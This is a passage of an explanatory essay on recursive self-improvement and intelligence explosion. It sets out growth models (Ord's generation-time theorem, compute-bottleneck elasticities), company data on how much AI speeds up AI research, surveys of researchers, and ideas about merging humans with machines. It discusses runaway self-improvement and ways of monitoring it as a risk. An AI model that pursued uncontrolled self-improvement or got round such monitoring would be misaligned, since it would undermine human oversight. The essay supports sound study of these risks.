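The λ value of 1.40 is itself suspicious. If λ measures duplicated effort, it cannot be above 1, but 1.40 would mean that twice as many researchers made 2.6 times as much progress. When effort and progress both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is 1 and the ratio is unchanged, β is 0.72 and there is still an explosion, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

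Ho and Whitfill's second method combined the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute after 2022 into one measure of research input. Their figures imply a ratio of about 0.96, just below the threshold, without accounting for a shortage of compute. A small error in any of the growth rates would be enough to put the ratio above the threshold.

The estimates have biases in both directions. Compute grew rapidly over the period, and some software advances, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help mainly in large models. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have depended on compute. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the ratio.

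The model is also being applied far outside its normal range, since Jones wrote it for economies that grow by a few percent a year. It puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so, as Ho and Whitfill observe, an infinite number of them could make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

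### Why an asymptote needs ever shorter generations

In the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, anything that grows faster than an exponential reaches an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite on every date. Ord suggests that this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' work, because output per researcher might then rise with the logarithm of A.

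More generally, if dA/dt = f(A) and f is always positive, the time A takes to become infinite is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

with the integral running from the starting level to infinity. There is an asymptote if this total is finite. The total is finite for A<sup>1.001</sup> and infinite for A log A, so only a narrow range of functions gives growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

That range becomes much wider once the model includes the time needed to build each new system. An AI system helps to design a successor, which people or machines must train and test before it can join the research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows by A<sup>2</sup> per year. If it grew continuously, it would become infinite after one year. With one-year generations, it instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is extremely fast, but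 capability stays finite after any finite number of generations.

Infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time only if the steps become shorter and shorter. Let T<sub>n</sub> be the length of the nth generation and ΔA<sub>n</sub> the capability it adds. Ord's theorem says that capability passes every finite level before some finite date if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity:

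A(t) has a singularity ⇔ ΣT<sub>n</sub> < ∞ and ΣΔA<sub>n</sub> = +∞

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A never passes that total, however many generations there are. If the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before that date.

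An asymptote requires both conditions. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years. The generations get shorter, but their total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if each generation multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is now finite and the total gain is infinite, so there is an asymptote. But it comes after about 101 years, and by then the system without an asymptote would have been far ahead for almost a century. Singular growth is therefore not always faster or more dangerous than growth without an asymptote.

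### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff provided a simple case in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, so that each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. With a first doubling of two years, the times form the series behind Chalmers's strictest sense of "singularity":

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

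Both of Ord's conditions hold, since the times add up to four years and speed grows without limit. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who refined the model, found that the times do not have to halve with each generation. If the nth generation works n<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first, all the generations together take about 1.64 times as long as the first.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers still have to build and test the new machines.

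| Years | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

The two histories are identical for the first three and three-quarter years, so someone who watched only those years could not tell them apart. After that, the floor limits growth to four doublings a year, so speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. The floor removes the asymptote, but this growth would still be much faster than anything people have had to adapt to.

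Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. The loops that improve AI vary greatly in length. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades, while designing better training takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffolding, the software that manages its instructions and tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

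Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar result in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a model in which each improvement feeds back into research after a delay. His "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder research has become. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, much as they do when Yudkowsky's k is above 1. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an advantage can at most double every six months. More compute or staff can bring the pace closer to that limit but not past it.

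The reproduction number can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder, which ends the acceleration. Calculating it for one laboratory at a time may be misleading. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.6, and each gains as much from the other's advances as from its own, their combined number is 1.2, so together they can sustain a process that neither could sustain alone.

### The case for an explosion in software alone

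Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI could start an explosion by improving software, even if the supply of chips didn't grow. Both also helped write the paper by Chan and colleagues that sets out the current version of the case.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a job of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 20 million researcher-days of work every day, and the estimate allows for a tenfold error either way. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

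AI developers can use better software almost immediately, but they have to wait for factories to produce better chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software again. If λ is greater than β, each round speeds up the next. Eth and Davidson also considered systems that shorten their own training, which would reduce the generation time. They did not suggest that training time could keep falling indefinitely, and Ord expects it to reach a lower limit.

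### The compute-bottleneck reply

The main objection is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of extra researchers may have to wait for the same machines.

How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory short of compute can make up for it with more careful thought. If σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits the whole process, however much thought goes into it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case. In Jones's notation, with γ as the weight of compute in research, the conditions are:

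| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition is hard to meet, because a negative β means ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If that were true, human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, so they examined how far the companies had shifted from staff to compute. They found a σ of 2.58, which means staff and compute substitute easily for each other.

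They then changed one assumption to reflect the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If so, progress may depend on the number of experiments a company can run at nearly full size. More efficient algorithms do not increase that number, because the largest models use the same algorithms and grow as well. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

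The second estimate deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this makes the number of full-sized experiments constant, so the data can hardly show how companies traded experiments against staff. The question behind the estimate is still a good one, because if researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolations from very small experiments already work, but nobody knows whether AI could keep improving them.

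Ho and Whitfill examined the middle case, with σ equal to 1, and estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. This divides every estimate of λ/β by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the explosion fades. Progress could still speed up sharply at first. If λ is 1 and the workforce suddenly becomes a thousand times larger, progress speeds up tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. The speed-up then shrinks as ideas become harder to find.

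A σ below 1 still allows a large acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a standard formula that uses a parameter ρ instead of σ, where ρ is negative when compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other. With a ρ of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. If compute and labour start with equal weight, the limit is 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>, which is 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 for a ρ of −0.2 and 2 for a ρ of −1.

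Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. One reason to doubt the lowest limits is that the field's ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either halting progress. This argument is weaker if the scarce resource is full-sized experiments rather than compute in general. A thirtyfold speed-up, if it lasted, would fit a decade of progress into four months. Bottlenecks are therefore a better reason to rule out an asymptote than to rule out dangerously rapid change.

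### Human tasks, data and training time

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers shortages of human labour and training data, as well as compute, as possible bottlenecks. If AI can do only part of the research, the part left to people will limit the pace, as in Thorstad's argument about the slowest step.

Solving this problem would take AI that can do more kinds of work, because greater efficiency only adds workers who cannot do the missing tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. One parameter measures how much an advance raises AI's output per unit of compute, and another measures how much it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Whether an explosion occurs in the model depends partly on how quickly that share shrinks. The model leaves out shortages of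 compute for training and experiments, so it does not resolve the objection in the previous section.

A shortage of data may matter less for AI research than for other work. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. An AI doing AI research can also test ideas quickly by changing some code and measuring the result. In biology, experiments are slower and their results less certain, so a software explosion might produce excellent AI researchers before equally good biologists.

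Training sets a more direct limit on generation time. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again, and more efficient training reaches a given level of capability sooner, but it is unclear how much time either method could save. A company might also use the savings to train a larger model over the same three months, in which case capability would rise faster but generation time would stay the same.

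### Chips and physical limits

AI can also speed up its own improvement by advancing hardware. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 article by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that returns have diminished much less in chip research than in other fields. In their economic model, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every part of the economy, 13 percent would be enough to cause explosive growth in the model.

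That figure is so low partly because the model assumes that tasks left to people cannot slow progress on the rest. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such tasks make the growth from AI trail off. They reply that growth could still become explosive if AI took over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the asymptote.

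New chips take a long time to design and produce, and new factories take years to build, so the hardware loop may have strong returns but slow cycles. The software loop is much faster but may run short of compute. A software explosion would increase the reward for building chip factories, but it would not make concrete set or machines arrive any faster.

Jafari and colleagues derive physical limits on self-improvement from power, bandwidth and the minimum energy needed to erase information. That minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit at room temperature, so a data centre that uses a gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> bits a second. This number is so large that power supplies, cooling and chip design will almost certainly impose tighter limits first.

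Ord expects a real explosion to have several phases. Progress begins at the exponential pace that human researchers can manage. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling. That ceiling might be a limit of silicon chips or of neural networks, far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

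### What measurements could reveal

Jafari and colleagues propose that companies watch for runaway self-improvement by tracking how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability, in effect measuring r. Ord's results show that this test is weak, because whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the process, and measurements cover only part of it. An r above 1 is some evidence of an approaching explosion, but r may fall later when the generation time reaches its minimum.

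The choice of scale can also mislead. If A has an asymptote, so does its logarithm, so switching between the two doesn't affect the test. But some other measures become infinite for ordinary reasons. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right makes a mistake once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9 percent right, once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, although the system has only become reliable at one kind of work. Ord says METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, since it could become infinite without the system being as intelligent as a person.

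He recommends tracking generation times directly and suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report them, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If capability rises more and more steeply but training a successor still takes three months, growth may be dangerously fast, but it is not heading for an asymptote unless training time also begins to fall.

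## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence about AI's effect on AI research comes from AI companies' figures about their own staff, code and models. Whether those figures amount to recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. A METR note by two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that some people use the term for any feedback from AI's abilities to its own development, while others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says that no system can do this yet. OpenAI's claim to see "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, is plainly true under the loosest of these definitions.

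Four developments are easy to confuse. AI may write much of the code. It may carry out research tasks, such as designing and running an experiment. Research as a whole may go faster. And the acceleration may sustain itself, so that progress would keep speeding up even without more people or computing power. None of these guarantees the next, and even fully automated research could slow down as ideas became harder to find. Burtsev adds that a self-amplifying process can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without such a process. Bigger budgets for chips, for example, would speed up progress.

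### Writing code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs itself. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

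The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Compilers write nearly all machine code, but nobody says that they do the programming. Growth in output is a better measure, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody was going to spend that long on them.

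Engineers also do more than write code. If writing code takes a third of their time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of only 1.4, because the rest takes as long as before. Anthropic already faces this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

Claude's code seems to have improved. Many of Anthropic's staff think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, though not all agree. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and the tasks people gave Claude may have changed over that time.

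### Research tasks

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic points out that real training runs have not become 52 times faster, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. But the task stayed the same, so the comparison with earlier models and with people is fair.

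AI is unusually well suited to a task like this because the goal is fixed and a program can check every attempt. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, show how much these conditions matter. According to the summary in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems.

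Anthropic has also given Claude a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

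How well a model chooses the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. The judge preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases and those of Mythos Preview in 64 percent. With so few cases, chance could move either figure by eight or nine points.

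Anthropic had also picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the researcher only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the model would win about 42 percent of the time, so a researcher would usually do better to ignore the model. The improvement from one model to the next is the more useful finding.

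Specialists have been less impressed by AI's work on research questions that a score cannot settle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. Still, this test is closer to real research than a speed test, because the agents had to produce something experts would accept.

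In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work. OpenAI made the measurements itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat.

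### Longer tasks and a larger share of the work

METR, which does not build the models, measures their time horizon, meaning how long the software tasks they can manage take people. This was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, which is slower than the 89 days in METR's January table but faster than the earlier trend of seven months.

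METR has nearly run out of tasks long enough for this measure. To find a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Mythos Preview succeeded so often that METR could only put its horizon at "at least" 16 hours, and METR (May 2026) calls any value above that unreliable with its current tasks. The measured trend may therefore flatten even if models keep improving at the same pace, and the tests may not detect faster improvement. METR can add longer tasks, but it then needs to know how long skilled people take to do them, which becomes expensive when each task takes days.

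Anthropic's September index estimates how much of the company's own research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26 percent of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or higher. None was at AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

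Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Even if its models rated everything correctly, the share of work that Claude led, 26 percent, does not measure how much faster research went. If all of that work was extra and the rest went on as before, total output would have grown by 35 percent (26 new units for every 74 old ones), though some of the new work might not be worth much. If Claude instead took over tasks that people used to do, the gain would depend on what those people did with the time. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

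### The pace of research as a whole

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey of technical workers, who put their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times, and an earlier METR study in which AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. The earlier study tested tools from early 2025, so it is better evidence of how reliable people's impressions are than of what today's models can do.

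Output per person also differs from the pace of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work is going twice as fast as it would without AI. This statement and the staff's answers could both be accurate. In the middle case that Ho and Whitfill considered, computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, so a fourfold increase in human output would speed up research by a factor of the cube root of four, or about 1.6.

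This kind of judgement still depends heavily on the people the company asks. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model scored too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative.

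The resources companies put into using AI for their own research might be a better guide to the speedup than what their staff say. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company short of chips would be unlikely to do this unless it expected a return. But OpenAI did not say what the share was, and growth from 0.1 to 10 percent would mean something very different from growth from 0.001 to 0.1 percent.

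### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines figures like these into a rough test. The condition does the same job as an r above 1 in the previous section's equation, but it uses quantities that companies could measure. It multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if

(return on research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

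The return on research is the long-run percentage gain in AI software efficiency from each 1 percent increase in research effort. The economists assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Computing power and scores across past models suggest that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the last number in the product 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point of capability adds at least 15 percent to effective research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

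The economists then estimate how much each point has raised the staff's output. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the staff's estimate of a fourfold increase is right, each point has added about 9 percent. At 15 percent a point, their output would have grown ninefold. On this estimate, the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain an acceleration. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may be even smaller.

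An average can hide a recent change, though. If the last 8 points had brought all of the benefit and the first 8 none, each of the last 8 would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The economists expect that the value of a point is rising.

The threshold also depends on the other inputs, and the table applies the same formula to several of them. The first three rows use published estimates of yearly efficiency gains that the economists cite, and the last row shows the threshold if research effort is growing faster than they assume.

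| Efficiency grows each year by | Research effort grows each year by | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

In the third row, a gain of 9 percent per point is already enough. But a tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. It would add about 15 points a year, on top of 9 or 10 from growth in training computing, whereas Claude models took more than a year to gain 16. The last row may be the more realistic correction, because OpenAI has quickly increased its use of AI for coding.

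The economists also estimate the value of a point from the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If companies spend efficiently, that share shows how much AI labour contributes. The economists multiply it by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the same one, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3 based on a 2023 study. Even at 0.3, companies would need to spend about half their research budgets on running AI to reach the 15 percent threshold. No company publishes the real share, but the economists think it is still low. Both methods support the same conclusion, though a better estimate of what capability is worth could easily change the second result.

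The note for METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and its writers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask companies to publish their spending on staff, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

Even if an acceleration began, it could be brief, because AI may be able to improve only part of the training process. If the other part accounts for half the cost, the process can never become more than twice as efficient, so a 52-fold improvement in one kind of code may make little difference overall. The economists also think that AI might improve much faster at tasks with clearly scored results. Research on algorithms could then advance quickly without a similar improvement in the abilities that matter to the wider economy.

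El Louadi observed that experiments in self-improvement soon level off. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that revise their own answers, instructions or code, and attributes this levelling off mainly to weak self-checking. Models often fail to correct their own mistakes without an outside source of truth, and even systems that rewrite their own code rely on benchmarks that people designed. However, much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, and AI used in a laboratory still has access to outside checks. Weak self-checking matters most where nobody can say in advance what a good result would look like.

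### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what that would look like, whether companies would release systems that could do it, and what the risks and remedies were.

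Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. They disagreed about what would follow, and sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about a shortage of computing power. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and usually expected the first to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many of both. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

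Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had seen confident objections proved wrong every couple of years. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember the field's broken promises, and sceptics added that companies need to impress investors. People who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join the companies, so the split may reflect who works where as much as the facts about AI.

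The sample cannot show how common any of these opinions is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers found ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants into some of them. The interviews took place before most of the measurements described above. One researcher suggested waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away, but METR's current tasks could not be used to reliably measure a horizon that long.

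The participants also doubted that outsiders would see much of the evidence. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI described recursive self-improvement in a December 2025 post as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

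In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines better chips and better software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a paper saying that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be automating research projects of several months by mid-2028 (reported in Exame, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, September 2026).

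Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the paper, had already gone further in May, when he put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. His forecast concerns who does the work, not how fast it gets done, since an AI could train its successor without human help and still take as long as people do now.

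## What merging with machines could mean

If AI comes to design its own successors, people may live alongside minds far more capable than their own. Chalmers lists four ways this could turn out for people: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people have little or no contact with the superintelligent systems, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. In inferiority, people share a world with the machines but are the lesser party. In integration, people become superintelligent themselves.

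Chalmers considers four options for humans after a singularity: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He rejects extinction out of self-interest. He thinks many people would also dislike isolation, which he compares to a culture that ignores progress elsewhere. Inferiority would make human lives less significant, and it may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people. It might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer, which leaves integration as the remaining option.

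These are self-interested reasons to want integration. Chalmers thinks the moral case is less clear, since someone could reasonably prefer to create an objectively better species. He also leaves open whether people might enhance themselves and become the first AI+, or AI+ might come first and then enhance people because its designers gave it that aim. If AI+ comes first, people reach integration only if its aims are already good, so integration cannot be what makes it safe.

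### Five things called merging

Chalmers has enhanced and emulated brains in mind, but people also use "merging" for much looser connections. The word covers at least five arrangements.

| Form | What it connects | Who could undo it | Does a biological brain remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External tools and AI | A person and a separate machine, through the eyes, ears, hands and voice | The user, or the company that runs the service | Yes, unchanged |
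| Brain-computer interface | Nerve tissue and a device that reads signals from it, writes signals to it, or both | The user, if the device has an off switch; taking out an implant requires a surgeon | Yes |
| Biological enhancement | Nothing; drugs, genes or new tissue change the brain itself | The user can stop taking a drug; a genetic change from before birth may be permanent | Yes, altered |
| Emulation or gradual replacement | A person's mental processes and a computer that takes them over | Nobody, once the brain is gone; whoever runs the computer can pause or alter the emulation | No, unless a scan leaves the original alive |
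| Society as one system | People, machines and institutions, through networks and markets | No individual; only many people acting together | Yes, in every person |

The boundary between using a machine and merging with one is not sharp. The blogger Tim Urban, quoted on organism.earth's *Tim Urban* page, says that capabilities make someone a cyborg, and that it doesn't matter "from which side of the skull" they come. That is reasonable as a point about ability, but a device's location can affect how easily a person can stop using it. Anyone can put down a phone, but an implant that writes signals to the brain could affect the judgement its owner would need to decide whether to switch it off. Gradual replacement also blurs the boundary between repairing a brain and replacing it. If tiny devices take over one neuron at a time, each step looks like a small repair, but at the end there is no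 biological brain to go back to.

### From Licklider to Vinge

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) modeled his idea on the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a certain insect, and the insect, which cannot eat without the tree. He hoped to couple brains and computers just as tightly, without surgery, through faster access, better memory and better programming languages.

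In 1957 J.C.R. Licklider tried to record what he did during his working hours, and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He thought computers could take over this preparatory work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

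Licklider described human-machine symbiosis as an interim period, and he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

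Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, published a report in 1962 on augmenting human intellect. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system and proposed improving them together.

Vinge (1993) argues in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that human-machine integration is a route to the singularity, and very likely a much easier one than AI. He reasons that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in developing the human mind, so building on a working mind should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing a machine that matches it.

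Most of the projects Vernor Vinge listed were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, artists to work with graphics programs as partners, and people to be able to use computers and networks away from a desk. He also wanted decision software to take guidance from its users as well as advise them. He suggested regarding a team on a local network as a "combination organism", and he thought the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else on the list.

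Vinge thought direct links to the brain would be harder to build, but that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel beside the existing senses would be harder still, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the electrodes already in place.

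Several of the modest projects have become ordinary products, but his argument that amplification would be easier than AI has not held up well so far. AI developers did not need to find out what a mind is before building models that carry out research tasks, while brain implants still serve a small number of patients.

### Kurzweil, Altman and Musk

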